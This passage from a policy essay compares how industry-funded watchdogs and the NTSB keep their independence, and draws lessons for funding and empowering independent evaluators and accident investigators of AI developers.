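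Reviews also seem to cost more when the FCA appoints the reviewer. Insurance Times reported that in one year, four such reviews in the insurance sector cost £1.9 million, while four by reviewers the firms chose cost about £784,000. Firms may bargain harder or choose less thorough reviewers, but the FCA may also be more likely to appoint the reviewer in difficult cases. The FCA's published costs include VAT only for the reviews it commissions itself, which would explain a small part of the gap.

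A firm that appoints its own skilled person has less control than a developer that hires its own evaluator, because it can't cancel the review or rule out awkward questions as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. The reviewer also needs the FCA's approval for future work of this kind, which gives it a reason to be thorough. But the firm can choose the most lenient candidate the FCA will accept, and the reviewer may hope to sell it other services later. No published study seems to compare the findings of the two kinds of reviewer, and outsiders would struggle to do so because the reports are generally confidential.

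### Checking a judgement

Pollution is unusually easy to check because two technicians can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, and a large difference between their readings suggests that one of them did something wrong. Vannutelli points out that an Italian town auditor's broader work is harder to repeat. Random assignment still seems to have helped there, so it may be worth using even when back-checks are difficult.

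Some AI assessments are more like pollution readings. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, a second team with access to the same model can send the requests again. Models' answers vary, but the team can repeat each request enough times to tell an invented result from chance variation. It could rerun only a random fifth of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, which would cost much less than a second evaluation.

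People can read the evidence for a conclusion such as "the developer's monitoring is adequate" in several ways, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A second team might therefore disagree with the first without showing which was wrong. Paying a bonus for accuracy could even do harm here, because an assessor would earn it by guessing what the second team was likely to think.

Back-checks can still cover the facts behind a judgement, such as whether the assessor read the cited records and whether the monitoring system was switched on. They are less useful for finding questions the assessor should have asked but didn't.

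Duflo and colleagues mention another approach, a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman. Whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could, for instance, have a developer plant a known flaw in a model or a set of records before an audit. The regulator would then know the right answer, even if the auditor had to use judgement to find it. The auditor must not be able to tell planted flaws from real ones, or it could report the planted flaws and stay quiet about the real ones. The developer would also have to keep the secret from an auditor whose approval it wants, so the regulator might need to plant the flaw itself.

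## Can an industry pay for its watchdog without controlling it?

An industry can pay for a watchdog without controlling its findings, but it is harder to stop the funders, or politicians sympathetic to them, from influencing how much the watchdog can spend, how fast it has to work and whether it survives.

Research money funded Gujarat's central pool for two years, so the factories never had a chance to fight over its funding. Five longer-lived bodies have faced such fights: the American audit regulator, an air pollution research institute, the US drug regulator, Meta's Oversight Board and an agreement on garment factory safety. They differ in who sets the amount of funding, who can stop it, who appoints the decision-makers and who controls publication. They also differ in what they did when their findings hurt the companies that paid for them.

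### A compulsory fee for audit oversight

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to inspect and discipline company auditors. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves. The fee for 2026 totals $306 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts* (2026).

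Each public company's share of the PCAOB's funding depends on its stock market value, and an auditor may not sign a clean report for a company that is behind on its payments. Audit firms pay only small registration and annual fees. If inspectors criticise a company's auditor, the company therefore can't respond by cutting the PCAOB's income, and the audit firm has hardly any money to withhold. In the renewal model, *g* equals *b*, because the industry pays the same after a harsh report as after a mild one.

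The SEC, not the industry, appoints the PCAOB's five members, and since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling it has been able to dismiss them at will. The PCAOB's budget and fee also need the SEC's approval every year.

The PCAOB has been willing to publish bad news about auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. In 2024 the figure fell to 39 per cent overall and was 20 per cent for the four largest firms. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Each firm's inspection report is public, but the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems but hides them from investors.

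Inspections also seem to make auditors stricter, as Lamoreaux's study of foreign companies suggested.

A compulsory fee does not stop a watchdog's staff from hoping for better-paid jobs at the firms they inspect. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine, including some from an employee still working at the PCAOB. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

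### Pressure from the budget

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed in June, when the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. It also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52 per cent, to about $323,000, and the other board members' by 42 per cent. The members had proposed a 20 per cent cut, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff positions during the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Its 2027 budget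 is lower again, at $350 million, and still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. That would be about an eighth less than in 2025.

Atkins defended the SEC's control of the budget as a "crucial check" on the PCAOB's power over audit firms, and compared the fee to a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The comparison is fair, since companies can't refuse to pay and somebody accountable to the public should limit what they owe. A regulator can survive cuts of this size, and the salaries were easy to criticize because the chair had been earning well over $600,000, more than the president of the United States.

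But the cuts came with changes that benefit the firms the PCAOB inspects. The PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

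Nobody has shown that lobbying by auditors or their clients caused these changes, and Atkins favours lighter regulation in general. The changes do show that a compulsory fee can protect a watchdog from the companies that pay but not from the politicians who set the fee. Companies can still lobby those politicians even though they can't withhold the money.

### Two funders with opposite interests

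The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study the harm done by exhaust fumes, because neither side trusted the other's research. HEI "typically receives balanced funding" from the two, according to its *HEI Sponsors* page. A finding that pollution is more dangerous than people thought tends to suit the regulator and annoy the manufacturers, and a reassuring finding does the opposite. HEI therefore can't secure its income by consistently favoring one of them.

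HEI also separates the people who commission research from those who judge it. A Research Committee chooses the studies and follows their progress. A Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, examines the results and publishes a commentary with each report. Kalkar and colleagues note that both committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Separating the committees also guards against a bias unrelated to money, since people who have backed a project for years may not want to hear that it failed.

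HEI's best-known test came with the Six Cities study, which Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published in 1993. They had followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found death rates 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups, facing costs in the billions, demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused and asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis.

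HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked a sample of the data against the original records, repeated the calculations, and then analysed the data in many other ways. In 2000 it reported a 28 per cent difference in death rates, almost the same as the original figure. It also found that the link was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide predicted deaths in the Cancer Society data. The central result held, though these findings left some room to argue about which pollutant was to blame.

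Two years later, researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that the default settings of a statistics program had exaggerated the results of their HEI-funded study of 90 American cities. Correcting the error moved the results in industry's favour, lowering the estimated rise in daily deaths for each 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre from 0.41 to 0.27 per cent. HEI organised a review of this and other affected studies and published the revised figures in 2003. The two episodes together are better evidence of independence than either alone, because a body that always found against industry could be siding with its other funder.

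The EPA and the vehicle makers fund HEI voluntarily, and either could stop. HigherGov, a database of government spending, lists an EPA grant towards HEI's 2025–2030 plan, so the agency still seems to be contributing. But in July 2025 it announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, the first EPA office on HEI's list of sponsors. If the EPA stopped paying, HEI would lose about half its usual income and the funder that counterbalances the vehicle makers. It would then have to shrink or depend on them.

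### Drug fees and the deadlines that came with them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Since 1992, the companies have paid fees for the review. The fee for an application with new clinical data is now more than $4 million, and a company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Industry fees of all kinds supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human medicines.

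No single company can threaten this income, because a company can't sell new drugs in the United States without applying to the FDA. The industry has more influence as a group. The law behind the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over the total amount and the deadlines the agency will try to meet. Congress then votes on the result. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers, so the agency has a strong reason to reach a deal.

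The FDA still regularly declines to approve drugs from the companies that fund it. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the agency studied 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved only half on the first attempt, and it still had not approved about a quarter by the end of the study.

Deadlines may be a greater danger to safety than the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between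 1.3 and 28. FDA staff disputed the analysis and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors and stood by their main conclusion.

A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested this was because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. Difficult drugs could also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which would produce some of this pattern without any rushing.

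The source of the money seems to matter less, at least for speed. In 2003 Carpenter and another group of colleagues found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when it had more staff, whoever was paying for them. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the fee system had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to the extra safety risks.

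However, the industry agreed to pay the fees in exchange for the deadlines, so the two are hard to separate. The fees gave companies a say in how long the FDA could take to review every drug, but did not buy approval for any particular one. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, this left some patients worse off.

For decades the industry also benefited because the FDA published its reviews of approved drugs but usually left companies to describe their own rejections. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 rejection letters with what the companies had announced, and found that press releases mentioned only 14 per cent of the agency's specific complaints. The FDA began publishing the letters in 2025.

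### Meta's irrevocable trust

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether Facebook, Instagram and Threads were right to remove or keep particular posts. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics and journalists. Meta set up a trust to fund the board so that it would not pay the members directly. Meta announced $130 million for the trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to the board's *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board*.

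The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) make these gifts irrevocable. Meta selects the trustees, who formally appoint new members from candidates the Board has voted for. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. Meta may check a decision for private information before publication but can't otherwise edit it. It must carry out each ruling on a post within about a week unless doing so would break the law. When the Board makes recommendations about Meta's general policies, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days.

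These rules protect members well when they want to overrule Meta on a single post. The Board overruled Meta in 14 of the 20 cases it decided in 2021, but this is a poor measure of independence because the Board chooses which appeals to hear and is likely to pick cases where Meta may have made a mistake. In 31 of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, Meta had admitted the error and reversed its decision before the Board ruled.

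The Board also hears very few cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, about 8,600 for each decision. The Board can affect most users only if Meta accepts its policy advice.

Meta's record on that advice is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The Board's five-year review, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, credits Meta with implementing 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives a breakdown of an almost identical figure:

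| Status of the Board's 317 recommendations, August 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Published evidence of full implementation | 60 |
| Published evidence of partial implementation | 47 |
| In progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published evidence | 47 |
| Declined, omitted or reframed | 72 |

Published evidence shows that Meta has fully implemented about 19 per cent of the Board's recommendations and partly implemented another 15 per cent. Some of these changes mattered, such as labels on AI-generated images. But the Board describes its funder's record more favourably than its own data justify.

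### The next top-up

An irrevocable gift protects only the money Meta has already given. Under the bylaws, Meta will use the trust's annual reports to decide on future funding, so the Board has to worry about renewal much as an auditor with one client does.

Meta's top-ups to the Oversight Board have become smaller. The annual report describes a contribution of $30 million in 2024, although Reuters reported a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million, which Reuters reported would keep the Board running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, thanked the company for supporting a body that scrutinises it in public.

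Meta has told members of its Oversight Board that it may stop paying for the Board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026). Platformer's sources said Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and had signalled further cuts for the next two years. Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. One option is for the Board's trust to set up a new body that would work for other platforms. That could make the Board less dependent on Meta, but no other platform has signed up.

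The law professor Kate Klonick, who has studied Meta's Oversight Board since its creation, thinks its financial dependence on Meta affects what its members say. "It limits their willingness to push back," she said in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, adding that for many members the job is a very nice paycheck. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech without warning the Board. The Board responded by welcoming the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. For the rest of the year it said little about reports that Meta's chatbots could hold "sensual" conversations with children, or that the company had suppressed research on child safety.

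Money is only one possible explanation. The Board had modelled itself on a court, and courts don't comment on events outside their cases. Carozza told Platformer that this comparison had held the Board back. The Board also became more critical with time. In April 2025 it said that Meta had acted "hastily" in replacing the fact-checkers, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) recalled. The threat to its funding has evidently not silenced it, since in October 2026 the co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections and of the "No Kings" Instagram account (Oversight Board, 2026).

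### Clothing brands and factory safety

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private inspectors hired by clothing brands had visited factories in the building before the collapse. Within weeks, brands and international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which grew into today's International Accord.

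Under the 2013 agreement, each brand paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh. A committee ran the Accord and appointed a chief inspector. It had equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The Accord had to publish each report within about six weeks of giving it to the factory, so neither the factory nor its customers could keep it secret.

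The brands found bad news easier to accept because the inspections they paid for were of other companies' factories. Bad news could still cost them money, since they had to make sure that their suppliers could afford repairs and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. The unions could enforce these promises through binding arbitration. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands, whose names remain secret, for failing to get their suppliers to fix hazards in time. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million.

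The Accord inspected more than 1,600 factories and reported that by 2020 they had fixed over 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many repairs were years late. A rival scheme run by North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, reported a similar rate even though unions did not have an equal share in running it. This makes it harder to credit the Accord's structure for the repairs, but the two schemes shared many factories, so the rival may have benefited from the Accord's stricter enforcement.

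Brands can't simply stop paying for the Accord halfway through an agreement, but they can refuse to sign the next one. Kalkar and colleagues, who want AI companies to pay into a compulsory pooled fund, consider voluntary sign-up the model's main weakness. The Accord also needed permission to work in Bangladesh. After a long legal dispute there, it handed its inspections in 2020 to a new council on which factory owners sit alongside brands and unions. The owners had contributed little of the money but gained a share of control because the inspectors needed access to their country.

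### Which watchdogs worked?

| | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | Who appoints the decision-makers | Who controls publication | When findings hurt the funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | PCAOB, with SEC approval | Congress; the SEC can cut it | SEC | PCAOB, within secrecy rules set by Congress | Reported serious faults in 46% of audits inspected in 2023 |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | Either funder, for its own share | Its own board | The institute | Upheld the Six Cities result |
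| FDA drug review | Congress, after talks with industry | Congress, at each five-year renewal | President and Senate choose the head | FDA, which long kept rejection letters private | Turned down half of new drugs at the first attempt |
| Oversight Board | Meta | Meta, once the committed money runs out | Trustees selected by Meta, from the Board's nominees | The Board | Overruled Meta on posts but was often mild about its policies |
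| Accord (2013 terms) | Brands and unions, by formula | Brands, when each agreement ends | Committee of brands and unions | Chief inspector | Unions took two brands to arbitration |

HEI did best at getting the facts right when money was at stake. Krewski's team checked the disputed study thoroughly, and HEI later published a correction that helped the other side. The Accord has the strongest claim to have made people safer, because factories repaired most of the hazards its inspectors found, though some of those repairs might have happened without it.

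The PCAOB and the FDA also work, in the sense that both regularly give their funders bad news without losing their income. Neither is independent of politics, and the FDA has let the companies it regulates negotiate its timetable. No comparable country has a version of either body that runs without industry money, so it's hard to say how much better they would do on taxes alone. Taxpayer funding would not have protected the PCAOB from the events of 2025 and 2026, because the same politicians would have controlled it.

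The Oversight Board looks more independent than it is. Its rulings on individual posts are independent enough, but they have little effect on Meta. Meta can ignore the Board's advice on the policies that matter more to the company, and it alone decides whether the Board has a budget after 2028. The trust puts some distance between Meta and the members' salaries, but it can't replace a second funder or a law that requires Meta to pay.

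## How do accident investigators stay independent?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a government agency with about 440 staff, investigates airliner crashes in the United States with money from Congress. The airline and the manufacturer can't choose the investigators, pay them or turn them away. The NTSB relies on the companies' engineers for much of the technical work but excludes them when it decides what caused the crash. It is therefore the main precedent for using a firm's expertise without taking its money or giving it a veto, although it has less protection from politicians than from companies.

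### Money, evidence and the final report

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the air safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Since a crash may be partly the regulator's fault, Congress made the NTSB a separate agency in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress as saying that no agency could investigate accidents properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from the others.

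Congress gave the NTSB about $145 million in 2024. *Title 49* of the United States Code (2011) requires the board to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what the board wanted before the president's officials trim it. A small emergency fund helps cover unexpected costs, such as recovering wreckage from the sea.

The same law lets investigators enter an accident site, inspect any related records and demand evidence with subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. Only the NTSB decides how to test the wreckage and who may watch. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years.

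The NTSB must publish its report. Other agencies can help with an investigation but can't take part in deciding the probable cause. The NTSB can publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, after giving the owner a chance to comment. In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, OpenAI decided what data the investigators received and what confidential information they could publish.

The United States Code's *Title 49—Transportation* also bars people who sue for damages from using any part of the board's report as evidence. This gives a manufacturer less reason to dispute the report's wording. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge enforced this rule by throwing out the report and parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

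The protection is limited, because the ban covers the board's conclusions but not its investigators' separate factual reports. A lawyer can use the facts in those reports and hire an expert to reach the same conclusion. Companies still have a lot of money at stake in what the NTSB finds.

### The international rules

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets similar principles for other countries. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence and control over how they conduct the inquiry. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

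The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can send representatives, who may bring advisers from the companies. The countries can also comment on the draft report. If the investigators disagree with a comment, the country that made it can ask them to attach it to the final report, but can't block publication.

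An investigation that avoids blame can still criticise a company's management. In 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. In 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow for a comparable conclusion about OpenAI's managers.

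### How the party system works

An NTSB employee runs each investigation and decides which organisations may join it as "parties". A major crash can involve a dozen parties and more than 100 technical specialists, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. Only the FAA has a legal right to join an air crash investigation. An airline, manufacturer or union can join only if its people, activities or products were involved and it can supply qualified technical staff.

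The regulations, as published by FindLaw, exclude lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Companies must also, where feasible, send people who had no direct part in the accident. The representatives sign an agreement to follow the NTSB's instructions, and the NTSB can suspend or expel a party that withholds information. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigators and give them its findings. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with METR's team barred the team from examining the company's own investigation.

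The specialists work in groups, each led by someone from the NTSB who writes a report on the facts. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the parties check this report for accuracy before it goes into a public file. NTSB staff then analyse the facts and draft the final report without the parties. A company can submit its own account of the cause and its own safety recommendations, but these also go into the public file, where anyone can compare them with the NTSB's conclusions.

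Finally, the board's five members debate the draft and vote on it in public. The parties can't speak to them during the meeting. A party that disagrees with the result can later ask the board to reconsider, but the board makes that decision too.

This arrangement gives the NTSB access to people who know the aircraft far better than its own staff could, but it also lets a company help assemble the facts from which the NTSB will judge it. A manufacturer can influence the conclusions without writing them, by leaving out an inconvenient test result.

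### What RAND found

Concern about investigators' dependence on manufacturers grew after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded near New York in 1996, killing 230 people. Investigators suspected that vapour had ignited in the centre fuel tank. Boeing had studied heating in that tank on a military version of the aircraft in 1980, but the NTSB didn't receive the study until June 1999, according to GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999). Even if nobody hid the study on purpose, the investigators had relied for almost three years on a company with relevant evidence they hadn't seen.

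The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned the research organisation RAND to examine the system. The magazine Salon (1999) reported that critics objected to potential defendants helping to establish the cause of a crash. Defenders replied that everyone involved had a conflict of interest. These conflicts can protect an investigation when the parties' interests differ. An airline that would like to blame the aircraft has good reason to notice if the manufacturer leaves something out.

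Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded in RAND's report *Safety in the Skies* that the party system worked well in most circumstances despite its inherent conflicts. They also thought the NTSB lacked training, equipment and facilities. An investigator short of equipment or expertise has to rely more on the company it is investigating, even if it never takes the company's money.

*Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006) quotes RAND's warning that concern about the system had grown as crashes became more expensive for the companies. RAND strongly recommended using more experts from government laboratories and universities. These experts would not always know a particular aircraft as well as its designers, but they could check the designers' analysis.

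### Pressure over Flight 587

The parties can also lobby the board members who vote on the findings. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001 after its tail fin broke off. The pilot had moved the rudder violently from side to side, so investigators had to weigh the airline's training against the design of the Airbus aircraft. Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB, said that both companies had put intense pressure on board members over the findings and wording. She thought the lobbying had delayed the investigation but not changed its outcome.

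However, the members changed the draft in American's favour. Their staff had listed the airline's training ahead of the rudder design among the causal factors, and the board reversed the order. Two members dissented, arguing that the change played down the training that had shaped the pilot's actions. Supporters argued that it matched the report's new recommendations, which mostly concerned the rudder.

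Elias doesn't claim that lobbying caused the reversal, and the board may have found the argument persuasive. The companies wanted opposite things, so pleasing one would have meant annoying the other. But readers could see that the staff and the members had disagreed. They would probably never have known if the same negotiation had happened over a private draft, as at OpenAI.

### The NTSB's sanctions on Boeing

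The NTSB can warn a party that breaks its rules, as it did with Boeing during the door plug investigation. On 25 June 2024, a Boeing executive told journalists about evidence that the NTSB had not released and speculated about the cause of the accident. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) said in a letter to Boeing that some of the information was either inaccurate or new to the investigators. This was its second such warning to Boeing that year.

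After Boeing shared non-public information about an investigation with the media, the NTSB let the company remain a party but cut off its access to the information the investigation produced. The NTSB also said it would summon Boeing to a public hearing in August, where the company, unlike the other parties, could not question other participants. It reported the breach to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing. The NTSB also said in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that it could still subpoena any records it needed.

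The NTSB could restrict Boeing's role because it had a legal right to the evidence anyway. The restriction mattered to Boeing because a party to an investigation learns early what the investigators are finding and can correct technical mistakes. METR would struggle to punish a developer in this way, because a developer that no longer wanted to cooperate could end the investigation.

However, investigators can't use legal powers to obtain records that don't exist. Boeing said it could find no record of its employees removing and refitting the door plug. Someone investigating an AI incident could face the same problem if the developer had not kept its models' transcripts.

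### When the government has the conflict

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed at Muan airport in South Korea with its wheels up. It overran the runway and hit a concrete-reinforced mound that supported navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. The official investigators belonged to the transport ministry, which was responsible for the airport and for approving structures like the mound.

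The investigation board's chairman, a former ministry official, offered to resign about a week after the crash. The ministry also removed its head of aviation policy, who sat on the board, from the inquiry. These steps dealt with the most obvious personal conflicts, but the board still belonged to the ministry.

In July 2025 the investigators said that the pilots appeared to have shut down the less damaged engine after a bird strike. Bereaved families objected that this blamed the pilots before the evidence was complete, and the investigators cancelled a public briefing. The investigators may have been right about the engine, but their finding drew attention away from the ministry's mound, so the families' distrust was understandable.

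In early 2026 South Korea's parliament voted to move the board from the ministry to the prime minister's office. This is an improvement, although the prime minister also helps oversee the ministry. The American NTSB is more separate, because it belongs to no department.

An independent investigator can still lose its funding. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at refineries and chemical plants, has a budget of about $14 million, which Congress must renew each year. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the board, saying it duplicated the work of the environmental and workplace safety agencies. Congress kept funding it for the 2026 fiscal year, as it had after similar proposals during Trump's first term.

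The work of these bodies overlaps somewhat, but this can be useful. The other two agencies enforce rules against companies, while the board can also ask whether the rules or their enforcement were inadequate. If a regulator took over the whole investigation, it would have to judge its own rules and enforcement, which is the problem Congress tried to solve for transport in 1974.

Politicians can also remove the people in charge. In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, without giving a public reason. By law, the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Brown sued to challenge the dismissal.

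There is no evidence that removing Brown changed any finding. In January 2026 the remaining members put much of the blame for a mid-air collision near Washington on the FAA, another part of the same government. But a member who can be fired without explanation has a reason to avoid angering the president, much as an evaluator does with the developer that grants it access.

Vacancies can also do damage, because the NTSB needs three members for a quorum. In 2006 it had two vacancies and no permanent chairman. In August 2026 the board announced that its vice chairman, Michael Graham, was retiring (NTSB, 2026).

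Tight budgets do harm that is harder to see. Elias reports the NTSB's estimate that its investigators went to 62 per cent of fatal American plane crashes in 2005, down from 75 per cent in 2001. Over a similar period, the number of investigations that staff conducted mostly from their desks rose from 159 to 783. The NTSB said it was concentrating on crashes likely to reveal new problems, but investigators can't easily tell which those are before visiting the site. A pilots' union complained that budget pressure led investigators to neglect human factors, such as how training and procedures contribute to mistakes.

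### Do these investigations make transport safer?

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. It has issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them. By its own count, recipients carried out the recommended action in 82 per cent of the closed cases. That is roughly 10,400 recommendations, or about two-thirds of all it has issued, and some of the others are still under discussion.

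The percentage of NTSB recommendations that get an acceptable response is good evidence that regulators and companies take the NTSB seriously, but much weaker evidence that the NTSB prevents accidents. An airline might have made a change anyway after seeing the crash, and a minor change to a manual counts as much as a redesigned fuel tank. The NTSB also decides for itself which responses are acceptable.

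An investigator can get more of its recommendations adopted by asking for less. In the early 2000s the NTSB began working more closely with transport agencies when drafting recommendations, to make them easier to carry out. According to Elias, critics feared that this would weaken the recommendations. The critics and the NTSB could both be right, since a weaker but practical recommendation may save more lives than an ambitious one that nobody follows.

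A rejected recommendation would not always have saved lives. The NTSB wanted airlines to require separate seats with restraints for children under two. The FAA refused because it expected that some families would not pay for the extra ticket and would drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

Recommendations can also take years to have an effect. The NTSB called for less flammable fuel tanks after the TWA explosion in 1996, but the FAA did not propose a rule until 2005, partly because the technology needed more research. After the Washington collision, which killed 67 people, the NTSB judged the FAA's response to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One of them would have required a system that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy,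 said the system could have alerted the airline pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

Flying has become far safer since 1967, but better engines, simulators, air traffic control and regulation have all contributed. No good causal study seems to have isolated the effect of independent investigators, so it remains unclear how much safety is lost when a company or regulator investigates itself. The best argument for independent investigators is that a crash can't lead to a safer fuel tank or flight procedure if nobody finds out what went wrong.

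### An accident investigator for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled partly on the NTSB. More recent proposals focus more on what an AI investigator would need to see than on who should employ it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan recommend that developers keep records of what their agents did, and information about the system and the tools it used, and share both with investigators on request. METR went further in a 2026 proposal, asking for access to the models, staff and training data. But developers can refuse a request, so these proposals would need a law to work reliably.

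A 2025 California law requires large developers to report certain serious safety incidents to the state. This should make it harder for developers to keep accidents secret, but the law did not create a team to investigate them.

A statutory investigator set up like the NTSB would have the right to enter the developer's offices, search its records, question its staff and run the models involved. The developer would supply engineers to explain its systems but would have no part in writing the conclusions. In a case like the 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face could also be a party to the investigation. As the victim, it would have the technical knowledge and the motive to challenge an explanation that suited OpenAI.

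Congress could fund an AI incident investigator directly, or charge developers a compulsory fee like the one that funds the American audit regulator. Either would prevent developers from rewarding a mild report. A fee would make the industry pay for investigations of its own accidents, but it would not protect the investigator from politicians, as the cuts to the audit regulator showed.

The investigating body could start small, but computing could be a large expense. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days at OpenAI. At that rate, an eight-week investigation would use about $3.7 million, roughly a quarter of the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. Instead of having the body pay, the law could require the developer to provide the computing free. This would still be in-kind support, but it would not make the investigators dependent, because the developer could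 not withdraw it.

Hiring experts would probably be harder than paying for computers. Developers offer salaries that a government agency could not match, and an agency without enough experts would have to trust the developer's engineers. The agency could borrow specialists from universities and nonprofit evaluators, as RAND recommended for aviation. Many of these specialists hope to work with developers in future, so the agency's own staff would need to make the final decision.

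Another objection is that accident investigations are slow. A complex aviation investigation can take several years. If an AI investigation took that long, the developer may have replaced the model involved many times before it ended. The NTSB partly avoids this problem by issuing urgent recommendations before an investigation ends. An AI investigator could do the same, though it would have less time to check whether its first explanation was right.

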